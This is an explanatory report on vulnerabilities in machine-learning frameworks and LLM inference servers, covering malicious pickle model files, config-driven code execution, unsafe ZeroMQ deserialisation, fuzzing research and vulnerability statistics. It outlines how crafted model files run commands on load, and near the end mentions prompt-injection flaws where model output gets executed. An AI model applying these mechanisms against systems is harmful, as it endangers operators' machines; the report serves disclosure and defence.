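1. PyTorch opens the archive and starts the unpickler, which carries out the pickle's instructions in order.
2. Some instructions put numbers or text on a pile of working values.
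3. Another instruction names a function. Python finds it, importing the library that contains it if necessary.
4. A further instruction calls the function with values from the pile. In an ordinary model file, this function builds a tensor from a block of weights and a shape.
5. After the last instruction, the developer's program receives the finished model.

An attacker adds a call to a function that runs system commands, and supplies the command as text. The other instructions can still build a working classifier, so the developer may notice nothing. The command runs during loading, before anyone gives the model a picture.

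The Hacker News, a security news site, described two such models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Each opened a connection to a fixed internet address and gave whoever controlled that address a command line on the victim's machine. The models were probably demonstrations rather than part of a real campaign.

Scanners can search a pickle for the names of dangerous functions, but an attacker may reach the same function by a less obvious name. The unpickler processes a file in order, so code near the start runs even if the rest is too damaged to load. In *Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning File Formats*, written for the security company Snyk, Thoemmes (2024) warned that no scan can guarantee that a pickle is safe.

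### Which formats can carry code?

| Format | Contents | Can it carry code by design? | Other ways it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | instructions for rebuilding objects | yes | bugs in the functions it calls |
| PyTorch file, weights-only loading | the same, but PyTorch accepts only approved functions | no | gaps in the restrictions |
| TorchScript | source code and pickles | yes | bugs in the engine that runs it |
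| Keras | layers, settings and weights | yes, in custom layers | settings that name a function to call |
| ONNX | a list of operations, and weights | no, although custom operations need extra code | file paths that lead outside the model's folder |
| GGUF | weights, settings and vocabulary | no | memory errors in the parser |
| safetensors | weights and a block of text settings | no | libraries that treat the settings as code |

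Keras, a library for building neural networks, can save a layer that consists of the developer's own Python function. Its newer format has a safe mode that blocks such layers. But CVE-2025-1550 allowed an attacker to edit the settings inside a model file so that Keras called a function of the attacker's choice, even with safe mode on.

Thoemmes describes ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, as safer than pickle, but a table in the same article lists it among the formats that can contain code-execution exploits. Thoemmes attributes the risk to the custom layers that ONNX models can include. However, the user normally has to install the code for a custom operation separately, so an ONNX file is closer to plain data than to a pickle.

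GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, is plain data, but the program that reads it can still have memory errors. Cisco's Talos security group reported one, CVE-2024-23496, a heap overflow in the function that reads strings of text from a GGUF file. The file declares each string's length as a 64-bit number. The function reserved one byte more than that, because C marks the end of a string with a zero. Adding one to the largest possible 64-bit number wraps round to zero, so the function could reserve almost no memory and then copy in as much text as the file contained. A patch can remove such a bug without changing the format, whereas pickle files can call functions by design.

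### How plain settings became code

The Safetensors file format, developed by Hugging Face, stores only weights and a JSON object (structured text). A program also needs settings for building the model, which some libraries read from the JSON or from a separate file. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found three libraries in which an attacker could use those settings to run code.

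All three used Hydra, a tool maintained by Meta that builds Python objects from settings. The settings name a class, such as a type of neural-network layer, and Hydra creates an object of that class with the given values. Hydra also calls any function named in the settings. An attacker could therefore replace the layer's name with the name of a function that executes Python code.

| Library | Developer | Where the attacker's settings go |
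|---|---|---|
| NeMo | Nvidia | a settings file inside the model archive |
| Uni2TS | Salesforce | a settings file next to the safetensors file |
| FlexTok | Apple and the Swiss university EPFL | that settings file, or the safetensors file itself |

FlexTok decoded the text in a safetensors file with a Python function that can use up memory or crash the process but cannot run arbitrary code. The risk of code execution arose when FlexTok passed the decoded settings to Hydra.

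Hydra's developers responded with a warning and a list of forbidden names, but Unit 42 found the list easy to evade. A Python function can have several names, because a module that imports a function also makes it available under the module's own name. NeMo's fix is stronger because it finds the object a name refers to, then checks that the object belongs to an expected class or module.

By January 2026, Hugging Face had more than 700 models in NeMo's format, and the flaw had probably existed since 2020. Unit 42 knew of no attack that used any of the three flaws, and all three developers had fixed their code. But Unit 42 had also counted over a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way. A library can use Hydra safely, so these are not necessarily vulnerable.

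### The loading mode that PyTorch recommended

PyTorch's weights-only mode still uses pickle but allows only functions on an approved list. vLLM relied on this mode when it accepted embeddings from users. PyTorch's documentation recommended the mode for years, until the conference talk *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (Zhou and Song, 2025) showed how a file could run code despite this restriction.

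Zhou and Song, security engineers at Alibaba Cloud, used TorchScript in their attack, a format for running PyTorch models without Python. According to Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-TCHST-301*, a TorchScript file contains the model's source code as well as pickles. PyTorch's ordinary loading function also accepted these files and passed them to a separate loader that was not restricted by the list of approved functions. TorchScript's language is much more limited than Python, so the file could not simply call a system command. Zhou and Song found several flaws in the TorchScript engine before they managed to run code.

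This became CVE-2025-32434, with a severity score of 9.3 in OSV's *PyTorch* (2025). GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) lists every version before 2.6.0 as affected. Version 2.6.0 came out in January 2025 and also made weights-only loading the default. The advisory followed in April, by which time people who had upgraded promptly already had the fix, but people on older versions did not, even if they had followed the official advice.

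In January 2026 PyTorch fixed another flaw that Zhou had found, CVE-2026-24747. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes two missing checks in the weights-only unpickler. The unpickler could apply an instruction meant for dictionaries (Python's tables of named values) to other types of object, and it did not check that a file contained as many numbers as it declared. An attacker could exploit these gaps with a malicious file to corrupt memory and possibly run code. Version 2.10.0 added the checks, but Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in its bookworm and trixie releases as vulnerable.

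The Comparitech newsletter *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* describes an attack presented at a 2026 security conference that again combined TorchScript with weights-only loading. The researchers used it against OpenSearch, a search engine that can run models. The newsletter does not give the PyTorch version, so this may be the older flaw rather than a third one.

Weights-only loading is still much safer than ordinary pickle, because an attacker needs a bug to get past it. Safetensors doesn't use an unpickler, and is the better choice for a file that contains only weights.

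### A check that disappears in optimised mode

vLLM had a flaw much like the ones involving Hydra. A model's settings can name an activation function, a simple mathematical step that a neural network applies between layers. vLLM looks up the name and calls what it finds. To stop a model from naming something dangerous, the code required the name to begin with that of PyTorch's own package of network components.

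The developers wrote this requirement as an assertion, a Python statement that raises an error if a condition is false. Programmers use assertions to catch their own mistakes during testing, and Python skips them in optimised mode. In that mode, vLLM didn't check the requirement and called whatever function the model specified.

According to NVD, an unauthenticated attacker can exploit this flaw, CVE-2026-41523, by publishing a malicious model on Hugging Face. The attack works only if an operator loads that model with Python's rarely used optimised mode turned on. But an environment variable can turn that mode on for every Python program in a container, so an operator who wanted slightly faster code could have removed the check without knowing it existed. An ordinary `if` statement that raises an error would have performed the check in both modes. Version 0.22.0 fixed the flaw.

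### How copied code spread through inference servers

Many inference servers use ZeroMQ, a messaging library, to send messages between their own processes. The `recv_pyobj` function in its Python version receives a message and unpickles it in one step. Anyone who can send a message to a process that calls this function can run code in that process.

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces this pattern through several projects. In 2024, the company's researchers found it in Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its Llama models. They then found almost the same code in other servers. Some developers had copied whole files, and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with "Adapted from vLLM". Modular had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang for its Max Server.

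| Software | CVE | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| Nvidia TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | checks a code that proves who sent the message |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | replaced pickle with MessagePack, a compact data format |
| SGLang | none listed | incomplete fixes |
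| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | none listed | no fix |

Nvidia kept pickle but added a secret key that the processes share. The sender uses the key to calculate a short authentication tag for each message, and the receiver checks the tag before unpickling, so only someone who has the key can run code this way. JSON and MessagePack avoid the problem because an ordinary message in either format cannot specify a function to call.

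Some of the flaws were harder to exploit than others. In vLLM, the unsafe code ran on secondary machines that connected to a main one, so an attacker first had to control the main machine or interfere with the traffic between them. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives two widely different severity scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3.

Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some clearly belonging to working inference servers. Most of the sockets may have been safe from this attack, because ZeroMQ is also used by much other software, and many of the programs using it never unpickle a message.

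The pattern continued to appear after the report. In February 2026, Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) described it in LightLLM, which received its pickles over WebSockets, so a search for ZeroMQ alone would have missed the flaw. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-34754* (2026) reported another case in KTransformers, whose scheduler accepted messages on every network interface.

SGLang had several more such flaws. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, described one in the code that generates images and other media. Version 0.5.10 fixed it. In July 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) recorded another in a backup system for models spread over several GPUs.

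According to NVD's *CVE-2026-76850*, the LMDeploy server unpickled each message before checking that the result was the expected type of request. By then, any code in the message had already run. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* lists versions from 0.9.2 up to but not including 0.16.0 as affected.

### LMCache's open port

LMCache is an add-on that stores KV-cache data outside the GPU so that servers such as vLLM can reuse it. In its multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server, and vLLM's worker processes connect to it through ZeroMQ. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), an attacker could run commands on that server by sending one network message, without logging in. The flaw, CVE-2026-105192, has a severity score of 9.8.

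Most of LMCache's messages used MessagePack, which lets developers define additional data types. LMCache defined one that held pickled data. The server unpickled this data while reading the message, before checking what kind of message it was, so the check came too late to stop an attacker's code from running, as in LMDeploy.

A beginners' guide from LMCache shows why pickle was convenient. When a worker and the cache server cannot share memory, the worker gathers its keys and values, pickles them and sends the bytes to the server, which rebuilds the tensors. A tensor is only numbers and a shape, so sending one did not require a format like pickle, which can call functions.

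By default, the port accepted connections only from the same machine, which protected single-machine installations. But a cache shared by several machines has to accept connections over a network. LMCache's example for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, opened the port on every network interface. The official containers also ran the server as root, so an attacker would have had full rights inside the container.

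LMCache has since patched the flaw. The security company JFrog disclosed it on 7 October 2026, when no fixed version existed. By 16 October, OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) listed version 0.5.6 as the fix for affected versions from 0.3.9 onward. The new version replaces pickle with a fixed list of permitted MessagePack types. It also closes the port to the network in the example setup and stops running the containers as root. Because the message format has changed, operators will probably need to upgrade the cache server and its workers together.

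Connecting vLLM to LMCache's multiprocess server also let a single request crash vLLM's engine if it contained a malformed `cache_salt`, a value that keeps different users' cache entries apart. Version 0.30.0 fixed this in September 2026. The flaw scored 6.5 because it could stop the service but not run an attacker's code.

### Should a model count as trusted code?

PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as supplied with version 2.6.0, states that "Pytorch models are programs" and compares running an untrusted model to running untrusted code. PyTorch therefore does not treat the risks of ordinary pickle loading as vulnerabilities. TensorFlow's developers take much the same view of their own models. PyTorch's policy advises people to isolate untrusted models from the rest of the system and to prefer safetensors for weights. PyTorch's documentation, quoted in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1578*, also warns, "Never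 load data that could have come from an untrusted source."

This position is reasonable. Researchers often need to share new kinds of models, which require new code, and no file format can make a stranger's code safe to run. PyTorch therefore could not keep a promise to contain every malicious model.

But model hubs encourage people to do what that documentation forbids. Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, and libraries such as NeMo can download and load one by name in a single call. Developers often publish modified versions of popular models, so an attacker's version would not look unusual. To reduce the risk, Hugging Face created safetensors, which SecurityBrief reports is now a PyTorch Foundation project, and it shows users which functions a pickle refers to. However, Unit 42 found that Hugging Face did not flag safetensors or NeMo files as potentially unsafe, or make their settings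 easy to inspect.

Users of Uni2TS or FlexTok are hard to blame, because they had chosen models in a format designed to exclude code, and Unit 42 found no earlier warning that these libraries should load only trusted files. In practice, developers accept responsibility when they have told users that a way of loading is safe. PyTorch, for example, issued a CVE and a fix when a file could run code in weights-only mode.

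A similar disagreement concerns internal networks. PyTorch's policy warns that its tools for spreading work across machines have no authorisation and will execute whatever work they receive. One of these tools, TCPStore, takes an IP address as a setting. vLLM's developers supplied a private address, but TCPStore listened on every network interface anyway, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-hjq4-87xh-g4fv*. An operator who had entered that address could reasonably have assumed that TCPStore would use only that one. The vLLM component that used TCPStore also unpickled data from clients, so the extra exposure could lead to code execution. PyTorch's developers replied that listening on every interface was intentional, and vLLM added a workaround to make TCPStore use only the private address.

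## How are these flaws found, and which ones does testing miss?

Xiao and colleagues found the bugs they reported in 2017 mainly by fuzzing, which works well on image and sound decoders. Neural networks are harder to test this way. Researchers have since built tools that feed extreme values to the low-level code of PyTorch and TensorFlow, compare two ways of running the same model, or use language models to write tests and read code.

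### Why coverage says little about a neural network

A coverage-guided fuzzer such as AFL, which keeps the tests that reach new code, suits a decoder because a decoder has many branches. The decoder takes one branch for an image with a palette, another for an image without one, and another for a damaged header, so the fuzzer can reach deeper code one branch at a time.

A neural network has few branches, so Xiao and colleagues warned that a coverage-guided fuzzer could miss even a division by zero. Suppose a classifier adjusts contrast by dividing by the difference between the brightest and darkest pixels, using whole numbers. A plain grey picture makes the difference zero and crashes the program. Any ordinary photo runs the same line of code, so a variant that reduces the difference from 200 to 3 reaches no new code. The fuzzer discards that variant and can reach zero only by luck.

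Random changes to bytes also make poor tests because framework functions require arguments of particular types, such as a tensor or a list of whole numbers, and reject most random data before doing any real work.

### Extreme values for low-level functions

Christou, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *IvySyn*, avoided both problems by testing the C++ and GPU code underneath the two frameworks directly. C++ functions declare the type of every argument, which Python functions often do not. Their tool, also called IvySyn, works as follows:

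1. It wraps each low-level function in code that starts a test session when something calls the function.
2. It runs the framework's own unit tests, the small programs that developers write to check their work. When one of these calls the function, everything the function needs is already in place.
3. It calls the function repeatedly with values of the right types that are likely to cause trouble, such as empty tensors, huge numbers and tensors with up to 15 dimensions. The researchers chose these after studying about 240 TensorFlow CVEs and a number of PyTorch bug reports.
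4. If the function crashes, IvySyn looks up the matching Python function and writes a short Python program that should cause the same crash.

IvySyn tested 1,159 functions and crashed 184 of them. It produced Python programs that trigger 135 of the crashes, which shows developers that a fault deep in the C++ code can occur in ordinary use of the framework. The work led to fixes for 61 vulnerabilities and the assignment of 39 CVE numbers.

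The researchers also ran Atheris, Google's coverage-guided fuzzer for Python, on 308 TensorFlow functions and 283 PyTorch functions. The table shows the median number of crashes over five runs.

| Tool | Uses coverage | Knows the argument types | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheris | yes | no | 35 | 8 |
| Atheris with type information from IvySyn | yes | yes | 59 | 17 |
| IvySyn | no | yes | 71 | 23 |

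Knowing the types evidently helped much more than measuring coverage. IvySyn was also faster, taking about 9 hours on the TensorFlow functions, while the improved version of Atheris took about 85. But across all the runs, Atheris found 12 crashes that IvySyn missed, four of them by passing arguments of the wrong type, which IvySyn never does.

### Settings that are valid but extreme

*GPU-Fuzz* describes a tool that looks for memory errors in GPU code. Its authors expected to find them at unusual combinations of settings. For example, a convolution slides a small filter across a picture. Its settings include the stride (how far the filter moves at each step), the padding (extra pixels around the edge) and the dilation (the spacing between the points of the filter). These determine the output size:

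output = (input + 2 × padding − dilation × (filter − 1) − 1) ÷ stride + 1

An operation's output size must match its other settings. For example, an input of 128 pixels with padding of 1, a filter of 5, and dilation and stride of 1 gives an output of 126 pixels. Random settings often break such rules, and the framework rejects them. GPU-Fuzz therefore gives the rules to a constraint solver, which finds values that satisfy a set of equations. After each solution, it excludes one of the values just used and runs the solver again. It then runs the operation in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle (a framework from the Chinese company Baidu) under Nvidia's memory checker.

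GPU-Fuzz found 13 bugs. The paper's conclusion describes most of them as silent memory errors, but its results list seven memory errors, only five of which were silent.

Four of the 13 were out-of-bounds writes in PyTorch's own GPU code, and PyTorch's developers confirmed all four. They matter as evidence because the attacks on GPU memory described earlier used faulty code that the researchers had written themselves. One of the writes came from a transposed convolution, which enlarges an image. The program calculated the number of elements as a 64-bit integer, then stored it in a 32-bit integer that was too small to hold it. A similar overflow caused OpenCV's bitmap decoder to fail in 2017. But nobody has shown that an attacker could exploit the PyTorch bugs, and the tests used version 2.3.1, from 2024.

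In a separate comparison, GPU-Fuzz averaged 26 memory errors per four-hour run on PyTorch. This probably counts some bugs more than once, since the whole study found only seven distinct memory errors. NNSmith, a fuzzer that builds complete neural networks, found no memory errors but about 293 inconsistent results per run. GPU-Fuzz reported no inconsistent results because it does not check whether computed values are correct.

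Extracting the rules also takes a lot of work. Two researchers spent about a month extracting 45 rules for 13 operations, and the frameworks have hundreds of operations.

### Silent errors need a reference answer

After a silent error, the program keeps running with wrong data, so a tester can recognise the error only by knowing the right answer. Steered fuzzing, the 2017 method, worked because the researchers knew that their photo contained a face. Nobody can supply an answer by hand for every test of thousands of functions, so a tool needs an automatic source of reference answers.

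FUEL, a testing tool described in *May the Feedback Be with You!* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), checks each framework against itself. PyTorch and TensorFlow can run a model one operation at a time (eager mode) or compile the whole model into faster code first. Both methods should give the same answer, apart from small rounding differences. FUEL runs each test both ways and reports any larger difference, or an error that occurs in only one mode.

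FUEL uses one language model to write tests and a second to suggest what to try next, based on the outcome of the latest test, including any error message and the code it reached. After a right bit shift gave different answers in the two modes, the second model suggested trying a left shift, which had the same fault (CVE-2025-46152).

FUEL also found CVE-2025-46148, a bug in PyTorch's compiler that made a model return wrong numbers with no error message. To save time, the compiler merged three steps that padded, reshaped and split a tensor, but it wrongly assumed that a value was always positive when it could be zero. PyTorch's developers gave the bug their highest priority. In 2017, by contrast, Stevens and colleagues could not get CVE numbers for bugs that only produced wrong answers.

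Yang and colleagues reported 104 bugs, 98 of them in PyTorch, and 14 received CVE numbers. Developers had confirmed 93, rejected five because the numerical differences were too small to matter, and not yet decided on the other six.

The researchers also compared FUEL with other fuzzers over 24 hours. These are some of the results for PyTorch:

| Tool | Tests | Lines of code reached | New bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
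| NeuRI, which infers the rules for combining operations | 632,310 | 92,274 | 2 |
| TitanFuzz, which uses language models to test one function at a time | 40,721 | 98,487 | 0 |
| FUEL | 3,587 | 97,195 | 8 |

TitanFuzz reached slightly more code than FUEL but found no new bugs, which supports the 2017 warning about coverage. In another test, FUEL found six bugs with all its feedback, five without coverage information, and two without information about earlier bugs. The numbers are small, so the exact differences may be partly due to chance.

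### Reference answers from old bug reports

Comparing two modes cannot reveal a mistake that affects both. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues therefore used past bug reports to work out what a correct result should look like (*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, 2026). Their tool, TransFuzz, started with 7,466 PyTorch reports. From each one, a language model extracted the faulty function, the conditions that caused the error and the way to recognise it. TransFuzz then looked for functions that do similar jobs and wrote a test for each, with its own check on the result.

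A check that is right for one function may be wrong for another. Multiplying two numbers gives the same answer in either order, so a multiplication function has a bug if swapping its inputs changes the answer. TransFuzz applied the same check to a function that calculates remainders, where the order matters: 7 divided by 3 leaves 1, but 3 divided by 7 leaves 3. A language model that reviews each result at a later stage caught this mistake. Even after that review, about 29% of the silent bugs TransFuzz reported were false alarms.

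People can find these cases difficult too. In one test, eager and compiled PyTorch gave different gradients, the numbers used to adjust a model's weights during training. PyTorch's developers first marked the report as high priority, but after several rounds of discussion they concluded that the compiler's optimisations had caused an acceptable numerical difference.

TransFuzz found 79 new bugs, of which 31 were silent errors in PyTorch and 48 were crashes in PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore, Huawei's framework. Comparing CPU and GPU results, a common testing method, would have missed 30 of the 31 silent errors. Twenty-three had been in PyTorch for more than three years.

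Most of the silent errors would not change a model's answers. Seven were misleading messages, for example, and two of the four listed as wrong outputs only misreported whether a feature was supported. Of the 12 bugs that received CVE numbers, 11 were crashes and the other involved saving and reloading a model.

### Reading the code instead of running it

Static analysis looks for bugs in a program's code without running it. Ordinary static analysers usually handle one programming language at a time, so they miss mismatches between PyTorch's Python and C++ layers, such as the one in EmbeddingBag. In *Rise From The Ashes*, Yang and colleagues used language models to follow a tensor across those layers. Their tool, PHOENIX, works in four stages:

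1. A language model summarises known problems as general patterns. The researchers supplied 40 past PyTorch fixes and 16 types of weakness from the CWE catalogue.
2. For each pattern, the model names a function that might have the same problem, and PHOENIX retrieves the function's actual code.
3. The model describes how the tensor's properties, such as its shape and data type, pass from one layer to the next.
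4. The model checks whether the receiving code respects the rules that the earlier code relied on.

PHOENIX raised 36 alarms about PyTorch, of which 31 were real bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed 26 of the bugs and accepted 20 of the researchers' patches. Bandit, a security checker for Python, raised 172 alarms, of which one was a real bug. The Clang Static Analyzer, which checks C++ and CUDA code, raised 218 alarms, all false. Without the second stage, and so without the actual code to work from, PHOENIX found only 17 bugs and raised 26 false alarms.

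One of the bugs, a missing pair of parentheses, can be found by reading a single line of code, but a fuzzer would need the right arrangement of GPUs to trigger it. PyTorch divides a block of memory into channels that GPUs use to coordinate, and it checks that each channel number is within the limit. Suppose eight processes share a 2,048-byte block and each entry takes 4 bytes. The limit should be 2,048 ÷ (4 × 8) = 64. Without the parentheses, the program calculates 2,048 ÷ 4 × 8 = 4,096 and accepts channel numbers far outside the block.

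Yang and colleagues also ran two fuzzers that use language models. Together, the fuzzers found 20 bugs, and PHOENIX found only one of those. Static analysis is therefore useful alongside fuzzing but a poor replacement for it.

FUEL, TransFuzz and PHOENIX should improve as language models do. With a stronger pair of models, FUEL found eight bugs in 1,000 rounds instead of six, though the cost rose from $1.68 to $9.63. Even the stronger models are now out of date. Attackers can also afford these methods because they cost so little.

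### What counts as a failure

The bugs a tool can find depend on what it treats as a failure.

| Tool | What it treats as a failure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| IvySyn | three types of crash | wrong answers, and faults in functions that share data with others, which it skips |
| GPU-Fuzz | alarms from Nvidia's memory checker, and errors from the GPU or framework | wrong arithmetic, and overflows that the checker does not notice |
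| FUEL | a difference between eager and compiled mode | errors common to both modes |
| TransFuzz | a failed check based on an old bug report | errors unlike those in earlier reports |
| PHOENIX | code that breaks a rule set by another layer | 19 of the 20 bugs that the two fuzzers found |

Because Nvidia's checker misses overflows that run straight into the next buffer, GPU-Fuzz may have triggered other memory errors without recording them.

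Tests also tend not to count memory exhaustion. IvySyn gave each test session 16 GB and stopped testing a function that exceeded this limit, but did not count running out of memory among its three types of crash. The comparison between GPU-Fuzz and NNSmith excluded out-of-memory errors from GPU-Fuzz's total. This is reasonable when testing a framework, because a function that creates an enormous tensor may be doing what its caller asked. The application has to set the limit, so tests of PyTorch alone would not have found vLLM's missing limit on decoded audio. They would also miss faults that depend on the timing of several requests, which is why GRIEF tests complete inference servers.

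### Can an attacker reach the faulty function?

Many of these CVEs may be harmless in practice, because an attacker rarely controls the arguments of a framework function. For example, a function might crash when it receives a tensor with 15 dimensions, but the bird website always passes it a 3 × 224 × 224 image, and the person who uploads the photo controls only the pixel values.

Christou and colleagues reply that attackers can reach such functions through a "wrapper" application, a product that uses a framework internally. Their example is IBM's Watson Discovery, a document-search product that uses TensorFlow. IBM's security bulletins list TensorFlow memory errors as vulnerabilities in Watson Discovery that an attacker could exploit with a specially crafted request.

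The bulletins show that IBM took the risk seriously, but they do not identify which requests would reach the faulty functions. Christou and colleagues did not attack Watson Discovery, and IvySyn does not test whether a bug is exploitable in a particular application. Its Python programs call the faulty functions directly. This is useful to developers but proves little about a remote attack, because someone who can already run Python code on the server has no need to crash TensorFlow.

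Other cases provide better evidence. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* describes a single-layer TensorFlow model that works on expected inputs but crashes when one dimension of the input is zero. The bug's reporters built this model themselves, but a real service could use the same type of layer. vLLM's sparse-tensor flaw is stronger evidence still, because users could trigger it by sending a request to a widely used server.

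Whether an attacker can reach a bug therefore depends largely on which argument triggers it:

| Argument | Who normally sets it | How an attacker might control it |
|---|---|---|
| Values in the input tensor | the user | an ordinary request |
| Shape of the input tensor | the user or the application | a request to a server that accepts different shapes |
| Layer settings, such as stride and padding | the model's developer | a malicious model |
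| Eager or compiled mode | whoever runs the model | rarely possible |

CVE-2025-55559, which FUEL found in TensorFlow, depends on a convolution's padding setting and occurs only in compiled mode. It still has a severity score of 7.5, the same as several vLLM flaws that any user could trigger over a network. The CVEs that TransFuzz found score no higher than 4.8, although nearly all are also crashes. The scorers probably made different assumptions about an attacker's access.

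Christou and colleagues also examined what the 135 crashes they had reproduced in Python could do:

| Effect | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Stops the program, with no useful access to memory | 104 |
| Reads memory it should not | 22 |
| Writes to memory it should not | 5 |
| Not analysed, because the fault was in GPU code | 4 |

About three-quarters of the flaws could only deny service, even if an attacker reached them. Many of these came from failed internal checks in TensorFlow, which account for 22 of the 39 CVE numbers. The fix is often simple. TensorFlow's developers made the code check its input earlier and raise a Python error instead.

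The security policies of TensorFlow and PyTorch describe models as programs that the frameworks execute, so a bug that requires a malicious layer setting adds little to the danger of running an untrusted model. But TensorFlow's policy also lists input data as a source of risk, and untrusted input can crash a model that the operator had good reason to trust.

Projects can differ in what they count as a vulnerability. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) advises developers to define this in their security policy, and gives out-of-memory errors as an example of a problem that users might report privately. Two projects with equally reliable code could therefore have very different numbers of CVEs.

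## How common are the flaws, and have attackers used them?

Four research teams have tried to count the flaws in deep-learning software. Their results differ mostly because they looked at different software.

### Four counts

The largest and oldest count comes from *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which covers 3,049 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, PyTorch, OpenCV, Keras and Caffe. Its data stop in January 2023, so they cover frameworks but not the language-model servers that came later. Only 443 of the vulnerabilities were official CVEs. The team found the others by searching code changes for words such as "crash", "overflow" and "validation", then reading the results. TensorFlow accounted for 407 of the 443 CVEs, but it was the only one of the five projects that published its own security advisories.

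Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, examined 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects for building, running or connecting language models. (This is not the team behind Fill and Squeeze.) About two-thirds of the vulnerabilities came from huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software.

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) used search terms such as "llama" and "vllm" to collect 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 35 concerned packages with little connection to language models.

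Liu and colleagues counted ordinary bugs instead of vulnerabilities. They analysed 929 bugs from closed reports about five inference engines, including vLLM and llama.cpp, up to December 2024.

The table groups each team's categories by what an attacker might gain. The groupings are rough because a memory error can cause a crash or let an attacker run code, and some advisories in the 2026 study have several labels.

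| Study | Crashes, hangs and exhausted resources | Memory errors | Weaknesses that directly let an attacker run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, flaws specific to deep learning | about 38% | about 11% | no figure |
| Wang and colleagues | about 6% | about 3% | about 17% |
| Shifat and colleagues | up to 13% | none among the ten most common types | up to 29% |
| Liu and colleagues, bugs | 69% | no figure | no figure |

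Memory errors are much more prominent in the first study because the frameworks contain millions of lines of C and C++. Most of the projects in the 2025 study are higher up the software stack, where developers tend to use languages that check memory access automatically. The most common type of vulnerability in that study was path traversal, in which an attacker tricks a program into opening files outside its intended folder. Chat interfaces and other applications had 210 of the 529 vulnerabilities, while programs that serve or run models had only 28. A study limited to inference servers might well find a larger share of memory errors.

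The 69% in the last row overstates the danger of denial of service. Crashes made up 65% of the bugs, but 240 of the 603 crashes happened while someone was installing an engine or converting a model, before the server could accept a request. Among bugs that appeared while the engine was starting or running, 55% were crashes and 18% were unexpected output. Liu and colleagues examined 102 cases of unexpected text. The most common symptom was garbled characters, and other text was incoherent, endlessly repeated or the wrong length.

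These counts do not measure how likely an attack is, because they leave out how many servers use the faulty function and whether a stranger can reach it. Payments for new reports can also raise a project's total. A flaw may have a published advisory but no fix. When Shifat and colleagues collected their data, about a fifth of the advisories listed no fixed version.

### Are the flaws new?

Shifat and colleagues found no type of coding weakness unique to language-model software. The most common labels were for old problems, such as unsafe deserialisation and code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as instructions. But Wang and colleagues classed 98 of their 529 vulnerabilities (18.5%) as specific to language models.

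The disagreement is largely about definitions. Wang and colleagues call a flaw specific if it involves something characteristic of these systems, such as a model file, a prompt template or text that a model has written. Their 98 cases fall into four groups:

| Group | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Unsafe handling of model files, templates and datasets | 54 |
| Unsafe use of a model's output | 24 |
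| Flaws in tools for managing language-model projects | 16 |
| Flaws in training across several machines | 4 |

The first group includes 28 cases of unsafe deserialisation when loading a model. Shifat and colleagues would give this flaw its ordinary CWE label, which also covers programs unrelated to AI. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers would exploit the 16 flaws in management tools by traditional methods. They still count these flaws as specific because the damage affects language-model work, for example when a user can delete another organisation's prompts.

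Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, use a stricter test. They count a vulnerability as caused by a language model only if the attack requires the model to do something. For example, an attacker's prompt might make a model write harmful code, which the application then runs. A malicious pickle file fails this test because its code runs while the model is still loading. Only 41 of 2,888 vulnerabilities in AI software (1.4%) passed. Under this definition, Wang and colleagues' 18.5% would probably shrink to about 4.5%, the share that involves a model's output.

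Researchers had a similar argument about deep learning before language models became popular. Lai and colleagues reported that nearly 9% of the vulnerabilities they studied did not fit the CWE catalogue well, and proposed additional categories such as "improper validation of tensor rank" (the number of dimensions). A developer can see from such a label exactly what to check, but the mistake is still a failure to check input, which programmers have made for decades.

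Nearly all the crashes, memory errors and pickle attacks described so far are conventional by Ma and colleagues' test. They give one exception in vLLM, CVE-2025-9141, where the dangerous input is text that the model itself produced. The flaw is in the code that reads the model's requests to use a tool.

The conventional label for a flaw can still omit the model's role in it. Shifat and colleagues examined 100 of the advisories more closely and judged that 18 involved prompt injection, which means manipulating a model through its input text. The advisory for such a flaw may mention only that the program runs untrusted code, so a developer might check what users type but trust the model's output. Flaws that can be exploited only through the model may also be unusually serious. Ma and colleagues found that 21 of their 41 were rated critical, although that is a small sample from software for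 which researchers can earn large rewards.

### How many servers are exposed?

If anyone on the internet can connect to a server, its flaws are much easier to exploit. Several groups have scanned the internet for AI services, and each had ties to a company that sells security or privacy products.

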